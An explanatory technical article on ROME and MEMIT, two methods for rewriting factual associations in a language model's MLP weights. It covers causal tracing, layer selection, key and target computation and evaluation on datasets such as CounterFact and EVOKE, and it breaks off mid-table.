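# ROME and MEMIT: editing facts in a language model's weights while preserving the rest

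## Facts as keys and values in a transformer's weights

ROME and MEMIT are two methods for changing facts in a language model, the kind of neural network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. An edit might make a model complete "The Space Needle is located in the city of" with Paris instead of Seattle. Both methods compute a change to one or a few of the model's weight matrices (the tables of numbers learned in training) and add it to them, rather than training the model further on new text. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced ROME, short for Rank-One Model Editing, which writes one fact into one layer. Later that year, *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduced MEMIT, which writes thousands of facts at once.

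A model uses each weight matrix in every prediction, so changing a matrix to edit one fact can easily alter others. ROME and MEMIT both try to limit this with a preservation term, which penalizes changes to the layer's outputs on a sample of ordinary text. The main question about both methods is whether this rough safeguard protects the rest of what the model has learned.

### How a transformer predicts the next token

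A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. To write a passage, it samples one token, appends it and repeats. Nearly all such models are transformers. A transformer keeps one vector (a list of numbers) for each token position. The vector starts out as a fixed code for the token and then passes through a stack of layers, 48 of them in GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) and 28 in GPT-J (6 billion), two models that the early editing experiments relied on. Each layer adds two contributions to it:

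h^l = h^(l−1) + a^l + m^l

Here h^l is the vector at one position after layer l, a^l is the output of that layer's attention, and m^l is the output of its MLP. The running vector is called the residual stream. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the vector at the final position into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns them into probabilities.

Attention carries information between positions, always from earlier tokens to later ones. The MLP, or feed-forward part, processes each position separately:

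m^l = W_out σ(W_in γ(h^(l−1)))

The formula reads from the inside out. The function γ rescales the vector to a standard size. The matrix W_in then maps it to a longer vector, typically four times as long, and σ bends each entry, for instance by setting negative numbers to zero. Finally W_out maps the result back to the original length. (This is the arrangement in GPT-J, where attention and the MLP run side by side. In GPT-2 the MLP's input also includes a^l.)

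ROME and MEMIT change only W_out, written W from here on. Its input vector, σ(W_in γ(h^(l−1))), is the key k, and its output vector, Wk, is the value. These keys and values are unrelated to the ones in attention.

In this literature, a fact is a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Space Needle, located in, Seattle). A prompt states the subject and relation, and the model has to supply the object. In the Space Needle prompt, the answer comes after "of". Using a technique they named causal tracing, Meng and colleagues concluded that the model retrieves the fact earlier, in the MLPs of its middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name. The key at that position identifies the subject, but in a prompt of this form it cannot also contain the relation, because the words "is located in" come later and information does not flow backwards.

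### A matrix as a memory

The idea that a matrix can store pairs of vectors predates transformers by decades. Kohonen (1972), in *Correlation Matrix Memories*, built such a memory by adding up products. For each pair of a key k and a value v, take the matrix vkᵀ, whose entry in row a and column b is the a-th number of v times the b-th number of k. Add these matrices together and the sum W holds all the pairs. To read one out, multiply W by its key:

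Wk_j = v_j (k_j·k_j) + Σ_(i≠j) v_i (k_i·k_j)

If all keys have length one and are at right angles to one another, every dot product in the sum is zero and the multiplication returns v_j exactly. Otherwise some of the other values leak in, which Kohonen called crosstalk. Anderson (1972) reached the same rule in *A Simple Neural Network Generating an Interactive Memory*, from a model of the brain in which the connection between two neurons changes in proportion to the product of their activities. Presenting a stored pattern then brings back its partner "plus a calculable amount of noise".

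An example with two-dimensional vectors shows the leak. Suppose the key (1, 0) has the value (2, 1) and the key (0, 1) has the value (0, 3). Kohonen's sum is the matrix with rows (2, 0) and (1, 3), which returns both values correctly. If the second key is instead (0.6, 0.8), it still has length one, but its dot product with the first key is 0.6. The sum becomes the matrix with rows (2, 0) and (2.8, 2.4), and the first key now returns (2, 2.8) instead of (2, 1). The error, (0, 1.8), is the dot product, 0.6, times the second value, (0, 3).

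This crosstalk can be avoided by choosing the matrix W that minimizes the total squared error Σ‖Wk_i − v_i‖², instead of adding up products. With the keys as columns of a matrix K and the values as columns of V, that matrix satisfies WKKᵀ = VKᵀ. For the overlapping keys above, the solution has rows (2, −1.5) and (1, 3) and returns both values exactly. Exact recall remains possible as long as no key is a linear combination of the others, so there can be at most as many keys as each key has entries. With more keys, the memory can only approximate the values, so Wk ≈ v.

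ROME and MEMIT assume that training makes W_out a least-squares memory of this kind. For MEMIT, Meng and colleagues state this as a supposition and add that nobody has access to the keys and values stored during pretraining. Any protection the methods give existing facts therefore has to come from a statistical summary of keys.

The method for editing such a memory came from image generation. In *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model*, Bau, Liu and colleagues (2020) changed a rule in a network that generates pictures of churches, so that it drew trees growing out of the tops of towers in every later picture. They treated the feature vector at one location in the image as a key, and the small patch of shapes that the layer draws there as its value. They then looked for a new matrix that returns the new value for the chosen key exactly, while keeping the squared error on all the old pairs as low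 as possible. ROME applies the same constrained update to W_out. *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules* (2021) extended the method to image classifiers, and *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026) builds on it, using the example of a classifier that fails to recognize cars with wooden wheels.

### Single neurons or the whole matrix

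In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) also described the MLP as a memory, but used "key" and "value" for different things. They pointed out that MLPs hold about two-thirds of a transformer's parameters, and proposed that each neuron, meaning one entry of the long middle vector, is a small memory of its own. A neuron's key is the row of W_in that determines how strongly it responds to an input, and its value is the column of W_out that it adds to the output in proportion to that response. The MLP's output is the weighted sum of all the columns.

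To find out what the keys respond to, Geva and colleagues randomly picked 160 neurons from a 16-layer model with 4,096 neurons per layer. They collected the 25 pieces of training text that activated each neuron most, and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron. One neuron responded to text ending in a time range, another to text about TV shows. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses the same key-value view and compares the neurons with features from sparse autoencoders, separate networks trained to break a model's activations into readable parts.

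In the whole-matrix view, the key is the entire vector of neuron activations for a given input, and the value is the entire output. Both descriptions fit the same arithmetic, but they suggest different edits. If a fact is stored in a few neurons, the edit should find those neurons and rewrite their columns, which is roughly what an earlier method, Knowledge Neurons, does. If it is stored in the whole matrix's response to one pattern of activity, the edit should change many columns a little, each by an amount that depends on the pattern. One of Geva and colleagues' own measurements fits the second option better. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's neurons, and in at least 68% of cases the top-ranked token for the layer's output was not the top-ranked token for any single neuron.

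### What the two methods were for

Meng and colleagues built ROME mainly to test whether mid-layer MLPs store facts as keys and values. If they do, writing one new pair into one of these MLPs should change one fact. The researchers wrote that they did not intend the method for large-scale use. They built MEMIT for practical use, because models go out of date and lack specialist knowledge, retraining is expensive, and earlier editors had handled a few dozen facts at most.

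The obvious alternative is fine-tuning, which means continuing ordinary training on the new statement. Gradient descent then changes the weights to make the new answer more probable. With a single example this tends to overfit, so the model may learn the new answer for only one wording or start giving it for other subjects too. ROME and MEMIT use gradient descent only to find a value vector that produces the desired answer, then use a formula to calculate the change to the weights.

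Another approach is to train a network to make the edits. The best-known example is MEND, introduced by Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2021) in *Fast Model Editing at Scale*. It passes the fine-tuning gradient for the new fact through a small auxiliary network, which outputs a better-targeted change. For a matrix with 10,000 rows and columns, even a linear network from gradients to rank-one edits would need two trillion parameters. Mitchell and colleagues noticed that the gradient from a single token is the product of two vectors, so their network only has to handle 20,000 numbers. They trained it on sample edits, rewarding it when the edited model answered a related wording correctly and penalizing changes in the model's answers to unrelated questions.

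MEND learns from examples how to leave other facts unchanged, whereas ROME and MEMIT include that goal in their formula. Once trained, MEND takes about a tenth of a second per edit on GPT-2 XL, compared with two seconds for ROME, but the training takes hours to days. *A Survey on Knowledge Editing of Neural Networks* (2023) also reports that MEND gets worse, and eventually stops working, as edits move the weights further from those it was trained on. A later editor network, MALMEN, can edit thousands of facts at a time.

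### Datasets and measures

Most of the evidence on ROME and MEMIT comes from two datasets. Meng and colleagues made the first, CounterFact, for the ROME experiments. Each of its 21,919 records specifies a false fact to insert, because a model may already assign a high probability to a true correction, which makes the edit look easier than it is. In one record, the edit changes the position of Percy Snow, an American football player, from linebacker to goaltender. The record includes the prompt "Percy Snow, the" for making the edit and further prompts for checking the result.

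| Measure | A prompt from the record | The edited model should |
|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | Percy Snow, the | give "goaltender" a higher probability than "linebacker" |
| Generalization | Percy Snow plays in the position of | do the same |
| Specificity | Mike Curtis plays in the position of | still give "linebacker" the higher probability |
| Fluency | Percy Snow is incredible at | continue with varied text |

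Each of the first three scores is the percentage of prompts on which the model passes. Each record has two rephrasings, which can begin with an unrelated sentence, so the edit has to work despite irrelevant context. The ten specificity prompts are about other people who really are linebackers. Meng and colleagues chose these people because they expected the players' keys to resemble Snow's and a careless edit to change the model's answers about them too.

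These tests compare only the probabilities of two words. If an edit raised "goaltender" to 3% and left "linebacker" at 2%, it would count as effective even if the model's first choice were something else. The baseline for both scores is the unedited GPT-J, which already passes the efficacy test on about 15% of records and fails about 16% of the specificity prompts.

The overall score is the harmonic mean of efficacy, generalization and specificity (3 divided by the sum of their reciprocals), so one low score lowers it more than it would lower an ordinary average. An editor with 100% efficacy, 100% generalization and 10% specificity scores 25, while the ordinary average would be 70.

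The fluency score measures repetition as a weighted average of the entropies of the two-word and three-word sequences in the generated text. If a model only repeats the word "medicine", every two-word sequence is the same and the entropy is zero. A hundred different sequences, each occurring once, have an entropy of about 6.6 bits. A separate consistency score compares the vocabulary of the generated text with that of Wikipedia articles about subjects for which the new fact is true, here actual goaltenders.

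The other dataset, zsRE, is older. Levy, Seo and colleagues (2017), in *Zero-Shot Relation Extraction via Reading Comprehension*, paid crowd workers to write question templates for 120 relations in the database Wikidata. Filling in names gave them more than 30 million examples for training systems to extract facts from text. Model-editing researchers later reused the questions. In a typical record, the question is what year the Panzer 58, a tank, entered service, and the edit should install the true answer, 1958. Each record also has a rephrasing of the question and an unrelated question, such as when the Wave Hill walk-off ended.

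zsRE and CounterFact use the same names for their measures, but the measures differ in two ways. On zsRE, the correct answer has to be the model's top prediction, which is stricter than CounterFact's comparison of two words. But zsRE's specificity test is much weaker, because a random unrelated question is unlikely to reveal spillover. When Meng and colleagues tried seven editors on GPT-2 XL, one fact at a time, all of them scored between 23% and 25% on specificity, and so did the unedited model.

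Edits can be made in a batch or in sequence. Batch editing writes many facts in a single computation, which can take all of their keys into account. In sequential editing, each edit starts from the model that the previous one left behind. This is harder because, as the small matrix above shows, adding a second pair whose key overlaps with the first will disturb the first value unless the update accounts for it. MEMIT works in batches. ROME can write only one fact at a time, so its results for 10,000 facts in the MEMIT experiments come from 10,000 edits in a row. Batch and sequential editing can also be combined by applying batch after batch to the same model, which would be necessary to keep it up to date.

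## How the layers to edit are chosen

Every layer has its own W, so an editor first needs to know which to change. Meng and colleagues used causal tracing, an experiment that corrupts the model's input and then restores its internal state one piece at a time to find which pieces bring back the right answer.

### Causal tracing

The experiment runs the model three times on one prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", whose correct answer is "Seattle".

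1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally. The experimenter records every state, meaning the vector in the residual stream at each token position after each layer.
2. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the starting vectors of the subject's tokens. The model can no longer tell what the sentence is about, and the probability of "Seattle" drops.
3. The restored run starts from the same noisy vectors, but at one position and one layer the experimenter overwrites the state with the clean one from the first run. The remaining layers then run as usual.

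Write P(o) for the probability of the correct object in the clean run, P\*(o) for the corrupted run, and P\*,h(o) for the run that restores state h. Then:

total effect = P(o) − P\*(o)

indirect effect of h = P\*,h(o) − P\*(o)

The total effect is how much the noise lowers the probability of the correct answer, and the indirect effect is how much restoring a single hidden state then raises it.

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly, with ten samples of noise for each. The correct object had an average probability of 27.0% in the clean run and about 8.5% in the corrupted run, and they report an average total effect of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one state at the last token of the subject, after layer 15 (counting from 0), recovered an average of 8.7 points, nearly half of the loss. Their appendix gives the restored probability as 15.0%, which would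 mean a gain of 6.5 points, so the exact figure is uncertain. States in the final layers at the last token of the prompt also had large effects, as expected, because the model computes its prediction from there.

The researchers restored only the MLP outputs or only the attention outputs to separate their effects. Restoring a single layer's output made almost no difference, so they restored ten consecutive layers at a time. At the last subject token, restoring the MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. At the last token of the prompt, attention had the larger effect, which peaked around layer 32. They concluded from these results that the middle MLPs retrieve the fact, and proposed that attention in later layers then carries it to the end of the prompt.

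The pattern was similar in models from GPT-2 Medium to the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, although the peak layers differed. It also held when the noise covered the token after the subject. The noise has to be strong, because at a third of the usual strength the total effect became too small to divide among states.

Meng and colleagues show several exceptions to these averages. When GPT-2 XL recalls that Microsoft made Windows Media Player, the decisive token is "Windows", and the last words of the name contribute little. For the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric it is "Mitsubishi", and for the place where Madame de Montesson died it is mainly "Madame". In another case, no part of the subject's name has much effect, and the model seems to infer from the word "performing" that a musician plays the piano. ROME and MEMIT always take the key from the last subject token, so an edit to the maker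 of Windows Media Player is made at "Player", where the model does little of the original lookup.

### The test with severed MLPs

Restoring a state can help because the state already contains the fact, or because it identifies the subject clearly enough for later MLPs to retrieve the fact. To separate these possibilities, Meng and colleagues recorded each MLP's output at that position in the corrupted run, then repeated the restored runs with the later MLP outputs fixed at those values. The clean state could still pass up the residual stream, but it could no longer affect the MLP outputs.

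In GPT-2 XL, severing the MLPs removed the effect of states in the lowest layers, while states in higher layers kept most of theirs. The lookup therefore seems to happen in the layers between. Severing attention in the same way produced no such transition. ROME edits layer 18, which is at the center of the MLPs' effects and roughly where the transition ends.

For MEMIT, Meng and colleagues ran the test on GPT-J with 501 facts to choose a range of layers. The gap between the normal effect and the effect with severed MLPs was large up to layer 8 and then shrank. They took the layers with the largest gap, 3 to 8, as the critical layers. For GPT-NeoX they chose layers 6 to 10, but they show the severed test only for GPT-J. Both ranges lie in the first third of their model, so "middle" describes them only loosely.

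Choosing the range also takes some judgment. The gap at a given layer reflects the combined effect of all the MLPs after it, so the test cannot measure how much any single MLP contributes. Friedman and Song (2026), in *Circuit-Diff*, repeated the test on Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, with a slightly different criterion. They looked for the largest difference between severing the MLPs and severing attention, and arrived at layers 3 to 10.

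### Trying the edit in different places

Tracing shows where a fact passes through the model when it answers. To test whether that is also a good place to change the fact, Meng and colleagues applied ROME at each combination of layer and token in GPT-2 XL. Edits worked best at the last subject token, where generalization and specificity both peaked in the middle layers, with generalization highest at layer 18. Edits at earlier or later tokens generalized poorly, affected other subjects, or both.

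The ROME paper also reports an edit to attention at layer 33, near the peak of attention's effects, using fine-tuning with a limit on how far each weight could move. After an edit that moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome, both the attention-edited model and the ROME-edited model gave the new location on the original prompt. But when asked what the Eiffel Tower is, the attention-edited model called it a symbol of France, while the ROME-edited model called it the symbol of Rome. This fits the idea that late attention only reads out a fact stored elsewhere. However, the two edits used different methods as well as different parts of the model, so the comparison cannot show that the choice of part alone made the difference.

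The MEMIT experiments on GPT-J are more direct. Meng and colleagues compared edits to four sets of layers from the region with strong tracing effects and one set of late MLPs with weak effects. Within the strong region, editing more layers improved the scores. Editing the late MLPs gave considerably worse results, as did editing attention in early or late layers.

The fine-tuning baselines in the ROME experiments fit the theory less well. Meng and colleagues searched for the best layer on 50 CounterFact records, changing the same matrix that ROME changes. For ordinary fine-tuning, the best was layer 1 in GPT-2 XL and layer 21 in GPT-J. When they limited the size of the changes, it was layer 0 in both models. None of these layers is where the facts appear to be stored according to tracing, so the best layer depends at least partly on how the editing method computes its change.

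### Whether tracing predicts where an edit will work

In ROME's sweep, the layers with the strongest average tracing effects are also the layers where edits work best on average. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) asked whether this relationship holds for individual facts. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, and facts are best edited where they are stored, then a fact that traces strongly to layer 9 should be easier to edit there than one that does not.

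They took 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completes correctly and traced each one, restoring MLP outputs in five adjacent layers at a time. To compare facts, they divided the indirect effect by the total effect, which gives the share of the lost probability that a restoration recovers. For "The Space Needle is in the city of", noise lowered the probability of "Seattle" from 92.3% to 0.1%, so restoring it to 46.2% would score 0.5. For many facts, restoration had its strongest effect outside the layers MEMIT edits, in the first three layers or around layers 16 to 20.

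The researchers then edited each fact with ROME at nine different layers. They measured success with the rewrite score, a graded version of efficacy. The score is the increase in the new object's probability divided by the largest possible increase, so raising the probability from 10% to 55% scores 0.5. At ROME's default layer in GPT-J (layer 5 in Meng and colleagues' numbering, layer 6 in the researchers'), the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero.

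Hase and colleagues also fitted regressions to find how much of the variation in success each factor explains. The table gives the results for ROME, including those for their versions of the generalization and specificity scores.

| Score | Explained by the choice of layer | Explained by the tracing effect | Explained by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy (rewrite score) | 94.7% | 1.6% | 94.8% |
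| Generalization | 27.9% | 0.1% | 30.3% |
| Specificity | 1.1% | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| Average of the three scores | 62.0% | 0.3% | 62.9% |

The top row is the best-known result, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last. Most of the variation is therefore between the last layer and the others, which leaves little for tracing to predict among the others. The generalization scores avoid much of this problem because they vary more within each layer. For these scores, adding the tracing effect to the choice of layer still explained only another 2.4% of the variation.

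The specificity row concerns how well an edit preserves other facts. Neither the layer nor the tracing effect explained much of why some edits disturbed similar subjects and others did not. Average specificity can still differ between layers, as it did in ROME's sweep, but choosing a good layer does little to ensure that a particular edit will leave similar subjects alone. Hase and colleagues also measured how much an edit changed the model's general description of the subject, using text that followed prompts like "Paris is a". Later layers generally did better on this measure, which was the opposite of the trend for the other scores.

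In case inserting a false fact was the wrong task for tracing, the researchers tried four others: erasing a fact, strengthening it, making the model give the answer it gave under noise, and making it give the correct answer despite the noise. They used ROME, MEMIT and two kinds of fine-tuning. Tracing helped most on the fourth task, which closely resembles the tracing experiment, but even there it explained at most 3.2% more of the variation in the rewrite score than the layer alone did. Results were much the same for GPT-2 XL, for zsRE, and for the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers.

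Their explanation is that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do," and that an edit can override a fact without changing the place where the model stores it. Every layer adds to the residual stream, so a large enough addition at one layer can outweigh what several others contribute.

Meng and colleagues had already conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could store any fact equally well. If so, there is no reason to expect a fact's own trace to identify the best layer for editing it. The two groups disagree about how surprising this mismatch is. Both cite Zhao and colleagues' 2021 study of BERT, an older transformer. Meng and colleagues take it to show that layers can be swapped with little effect, while Hase and colleagues take it to show that arbitrary swaps badly damage a model.

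Hase and colleagues' results undermine the use of tracing to pick a layer, which is a narrower challenge than their paper's title suggests. They accept that tracing helped to identify the last subject token as the place to edit, and that editing experiments support choosing MLPs over attention. ROME's sweep isn't enough to justify picking a layer by tracing, because an agreement between two averages in one model could be a coincidence. A proper test requires the same comparison in other models.

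### Evidence from 2026

*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) makes that comparison for two models, LLaDA and Dream, which fill in masked words instead of always writing from left to right. In LLaDA, ranking groups of layers by tracing effect gave almost the same order as ranking them by editing success, with a rank correlation of 0.98. In Dream, the correlation was 0.33. Tracing effects there fell after the early-to-middle layers, but edits still worked across a much wider range of layers. Poor measurement is unlikely to explain this mismatch, since two other ways of locating the facts agreed closely with tracing in both models.

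In *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) edited facts at every layer with R-ROME, a later variant of ROME, and compared each fact's own best layer with the single layer that worked best overall. On CounterFact, the single layer reached 98.7% efficacy in GPT-2 XL, compared with 100% when each fact was edited at its own best layer. In Llama 2 7B and Gemma 3 12B, the difference was at most 0.05 percentage points. Choosing the best of dozens of layers after seeing the results inflates the per-fact figures, so using one fixed layer probably reduces efficacy by even less than these differences suggest.

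Tracing did not reliably find the best layer to edit. On WikiBio, a dataset with longer prompts, the best fixed layer in GPT-2 XL had an efficacy of 82.6%, compared with 68.9% for the layer chosen by tracing. Datta and colleagues propose instead picking the layer where the gradients for the old and new answers align most strongly, which had an efficacy of 74.8%. Across their experiments on GPT-2 XL, the gradient method's overall scores were only 1.94% higher than tracing's on average. They also report that tracing does better than picking a layer at random.

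Traces of individual facts may predict so little partly because they depend on wording. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) reports tracing the Eiffel Tower's location to layer 16 with the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", to layer 12 with "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and to layer 20 with a third wording. The trace for the Space Needle's location also moved, from layer 18 to layer 14, when the wording changed. These are only two facts, but an editing method that followed such traces would choose different layers for the same fact depending on the wording.

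Tracing may be more useful for telling kinds of knowledge apart. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) traces general rules in GPT-J. Formulas and verbal descriptions of a rule had their strongest effects in layers 2 to 4, and particular instances of it in layers 13 to 15. The paper's editing method changes the two regions separately. In models that also process images, choosing layers by tracing can have only a small advantage. In *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a trained editing network succeeded on 95.22% of edits in layers chosen by tracing and on 94.77% in the last three layers. The traced layers did better by a clearer margin on a finer test of generalization.

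Researchers still use tracing to set up MEMIT on new models. *Moir* (2026) applies it to three base models and their instruction-tuned versions, which were trained further to follow requests. In Qwen3 the peak moved from layer 8 to layer 14 after instruction tuning, so a range chosen on a base model may not match a trace of the version that people use. Trial edits check a range more directly. Friedman and Song ran them alongside their traces, comparing eight ranges of layers on the same 1,000 CounterFact records.

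## Turning a fact into a key and a target

Once an editing method has a layer and a token position, it needs two vectors for each fact: the subject's key and a target, the value that W should return for that key after the edit. An edit that makes the model place the Space Needle in Paris shows how ROME and MEMIT compute these vectors. Neither computation changes the model's weights.

### The key

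To get the key, ROME runs the unedited model on text that ends in "Space Needle" and records the vector that enters W at the last token. The words before the name affect this vector, because attention has already mixed some of their information into the residual stream. "Last summer we visited the Space Needle" and "Ticket prices at the Space Needle" therefore give slightly different keys, and an edit built on only one of them might work poorly after the other. ROME averages over several random prefixes x_j, short pieces of text that the model itself generates:

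k = (1/N) Σ_j key(x_j + s)

Here s is the subject's name, N is the number of prefixes, and key(x_j + s) is the vector recorded at the last token. The main text of the ROME paper describes 50 prefixes of 2 to 10 tokens, but its appendix describes 20, ten with 5 tokens and ten with 10. Removing the prefixes lowered ROME's overall score from 89.2 to 86.1. Tripling their number or adding 50-token prefixes made almost no difference. MEMIT computes its keys the same way, once for each critical layer.

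### ROME's search for a target

ROME finds the target, a vector z, by gradient descent. It runs the model on "The Space Needle is located in the city of", replaces the chosen MLP's output at the subject's last token with z, and lets the remaining layers run as usual. It adjusts z to make "Paris" more probable while keeping all the weights fixed. The final z is the output that W would have to produce for the model to answer "Paris".

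The search minimizes this loss:

L(z) = (1/N) Σ_j −log P_z(Paris | x_j + p) + μ D(P_z(· | p′) ‖ P(· | p′))

P_z is the model's probability with z in place, P is the unmodified model's probability, and p is the prompt. The first term gets smaller as "Paris" becomes more probable. With natural logarithms, it is 6.9 when the probability is 0.1%, 0.69 at 50% and 0.05 at 95%. ROME puts random prefixes before the prompt here too, so that z produces the new answer in more than one context.

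The second term protects the subject's other properties. It uses a separate prompt p′, "Space Needle is a", and penalizes z for changing how the model continues it. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another:

D(P_z ‖ P) = Σ_x P_z(x) log(P_z(x) / P(x))

The sum runs over all possible next tokens x and is zero only if the two distributions are identical. Suppose the unmodified model continues with "landmark" 90% of the time and "restaurant" 10% of the time, and z makes them equally likely. The divergence is then 0.5 log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51.

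How much this matters depends on the weight μ. The ROME paper sets μ to 100, whereas the appendix to the MEMIT paper lists 0.0625 for ROME on GPT-J. The change in the example would add 51 to the loss when μ is 100, far more than the "Paris" term could reduce it, but only 0.03 when μ is 0.0625.

ROME runs Adam, a standard form of gradient descent, for up to 20 steps with a learning rate of 0.5. It stops early if the loss falls to 0.05. The penalty cannot be negative, so at that point the probability of "Paris" is roughly 95% or more.

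The penalty addresses a problem that Meng and colleagues call "essence drift", but it failed to prevent some cases in their own samples. After a ROME edit that made Microsoft the developer of the video game Sonic Drift 2, GPT-2 XL described the game as a standard for Microsoft Office in one sample but still wrote about a game in another. GPT-J kept treating it as a game after the same edit, which the researchers tentatively attribute to the model's larger size.

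### Two safeguards for different facts

The divergence penalty and the preservation term protect different facts at different stages. When the target is chosen, the divergence penalty limits changes in the model's predictions on one prompt about the edited subject. When W is updated, the preservation term limits changes in the layer's outputs for a sample of keys from ordinary text.

The preservation term can do little to protect the Space Needle's other properties. The edit has to change what W returns for the Space Needle's key, and the model also uses that key when a prompt asks about the tower's height or architect. The model keeps those facts only if the new value still encodes them. The preservation term also does nothing to protect facts about the Statue of Liberty, because the loss contains no prompt about it. The later *MetaKE* (2026) keeps the "is a" prompt but also describes a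 version of the term that covers other subjects with the same relation.

### MEMIT's target

MEMIT optimizes the residual stream instead of an MLP's output. Let h be the vector at the subject's last token after the last critical layer, which is layer 8 in GPT-J. MEMIT looks for a change δ such that the model answers "Paris" when

z = h + δ

replaces h. As in ROME, the search averages −log P(Paris) over randomly prefixed prompts and leaves the weights alone. Each layer simply adds its MLP output to the residual stream, so adding δ to that output or to the state after the layer has the same effect on everything later. MEMIT works with the state because it wants the MLPs of several layers to supply δ between them.

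The MEMIT paper's formula has no divergence penalty, but *DOW-KE* (2026) includes one, with the same "is a" prompt, when it restates the target step that MEMIT shares with ROME. *DOW-KE*'s own method drops the target vector and optimizes the weights directly.

On GPT-J, Meng and colleagues ran the search for 25 steps with a learning rate of 0.5 and capped the length of δ at three quarters of the length of h. On GPT-NeoX, they used 20 steps and a cap of three tenths. The cap limits how much the edit can lengthen or turn h, so z can point at most 49 degrees away from h on GPT-J and 17 degrees on GPT-NeoX.

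A tight cap can also stop an edit from working. In *Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2024) found that some MEMIT edits to GPT-2 XL failed badly with a cap of 0.75. They raised the cap to 1.25, which lets z point in any direction.

The search for targets takes most of MEMIT's time. For 10,000 facts on GPT-J, Meng and colleagues needed 6.5 hours to compute the targets one after another and 0.9 hours to update the weights. Because the searches are independent, they could run in parallel, but each target is also computed from the unedited model, without accounting for the other 9,999 edits.

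Li, Li and colleagues (2023), in *PMET*, objected that h mixes the MLP's output with information from attention and earlier layers, although MEMIT changes only MLP weights. They gave the last critical layer one adjustable vector for its attention output and another for its MLP output, optimized both vectors together, and used only the MLP's part as the target. Optimizing the MLP output alone had sometimes failed to produce the new object.

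After 10,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J, PMET scored 92.8% on generalization, compared with 88.6% for MEMIT, but its specificity was lower (71.4% compared with 73.7%). The new target probably doesn't explain the better generalization, because PMET also makes larger changes in the earlier critical layers. When Li and colleagues divided the change among the layers as MEMIT does, specificity rose to 77.3%, but generalization fell to 78.4%. That is lower than MEMIT's score, possibly because both adjustable vectors feed into the same residual stream, so discarding the attention part discards some of the shift that produced the new answer.

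### When the context favors the old fact

Random prefixes make an edit less dependent on one context, but they are unlikely to mention anything related to the fact, as the preceding text in a real conversation often does. Park, Choi and colleagues point out in *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (2025) that MEMIT's prefixes start with common words such as "The" or "Because" and have little influence on the fact being edited.

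The CHED dataset puts a related sentence before each CounterFact prompt. For an edit that changes Michael Jordan's sport from basketball to soccer, one sentence says that Jordan started playing basketball in high school, and another mentions FIBA, the international basketball federation. An edit counted as successful only if the model's next 50 tokens contained the new object and not the old one.

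After 1,000 MEMIT edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the success rate was 90.9% with no added sentence. It fell to 72.7% when an added sentence contained a word linked to the old object, such as "FIBA", and to 46.4% when it contained the old object itself. The 46.4% figure probably overstates the problem, since a passage that begins with basketball may well mention it again even if the edit worked. In a separate test that checked only the next 10 tokens, MEMIT succeeded 86.5% of the time after a sentence with a linked word. When the same sentences came as a user's message in a chat, the rate was 73.9%.

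Park and colleagues' remedy, CoRE, changes the search for the target in two ways. It builds its prefixes from the subject, the old object and the new object. It also penalizes the squared distance between the model's hidden states under each pair of prefixes, so that the target relies less on any one context. On the 50-token test, CoRE succeeded 83.1% of the time after a linked word and 55.4% after the old object, with almost no change in specificity.

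### Only the subject is in the key

The key for the Space Needle would be the same if the edit changed the tower's architect instead of its location, so two edits to one subject can assign different values to the same key. When a prompt puts the relation before the subject, as in "The headquarters of Gazi University is in", the model's key can reflect the relation. But ROME computes its key by averaging over random text followed by the subject alone, so the key it edits contains no particular relation.

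The target therefore has to encode both the relation and the new object, so that later layers can extract "Paris" from it for a prompt about the Space Needle's location and something else for a prompt about its architect. The loss does little to enforce this. It rewards "Paris" on a prompt about location and penalizes changes to the model's predictions after "Space Needle is a", but it includes no prompts about the architect, the height or the opening date. A vector that makes the model answer "Paris" to almost any question about the Space Needle could still achieve a low loss.

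*Causal Path Alignment* (2025) calls this the "subject-dominant shortcut" and identifies it as the root cause of edits that spread too far. The high probability that the search aims for may make the problem worse. *Lifelong Knowledge Editing requires Better Regularization* (2025) reports that edited models give the new object a probability close to 100%. When unedited models recall a fact, the average probability is 39% in GPT-2 XL, 52% in Llama 2 7B and 49% in Llama 3 8B.

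### Measuring the overfitting

Zhang and colleagues tested how often the new object appears in answers where it is wrong. Their benchmark, EVOKE, contains 1,489 edits, each with questions that mention or imply the edited subject or relation but have a different correct answer. One edit changes the musician Spike Hughes's place of origin from London to Philadelphia. The table shows the average probability GPT-J gives the new object for each type of question, with an example from the Spike Hughes edit.

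| Example prompt | Correct answer | Unedited | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The profession of Spike Hughes is | musician | 0.6% | 54.2% | 33.5% |
| Max Mosley originates from | London | 0.3% | 2.5% | 1.0% |
| Spike Hughes originates from Philadelphia. Max Mosley originates from | London | 4.6% | 26.1% | 18.3% |
| What famous food is associated with the city where Spike Hughes originates from? | cheesesteaks | 0.3% | 41.0% | 25.8% |

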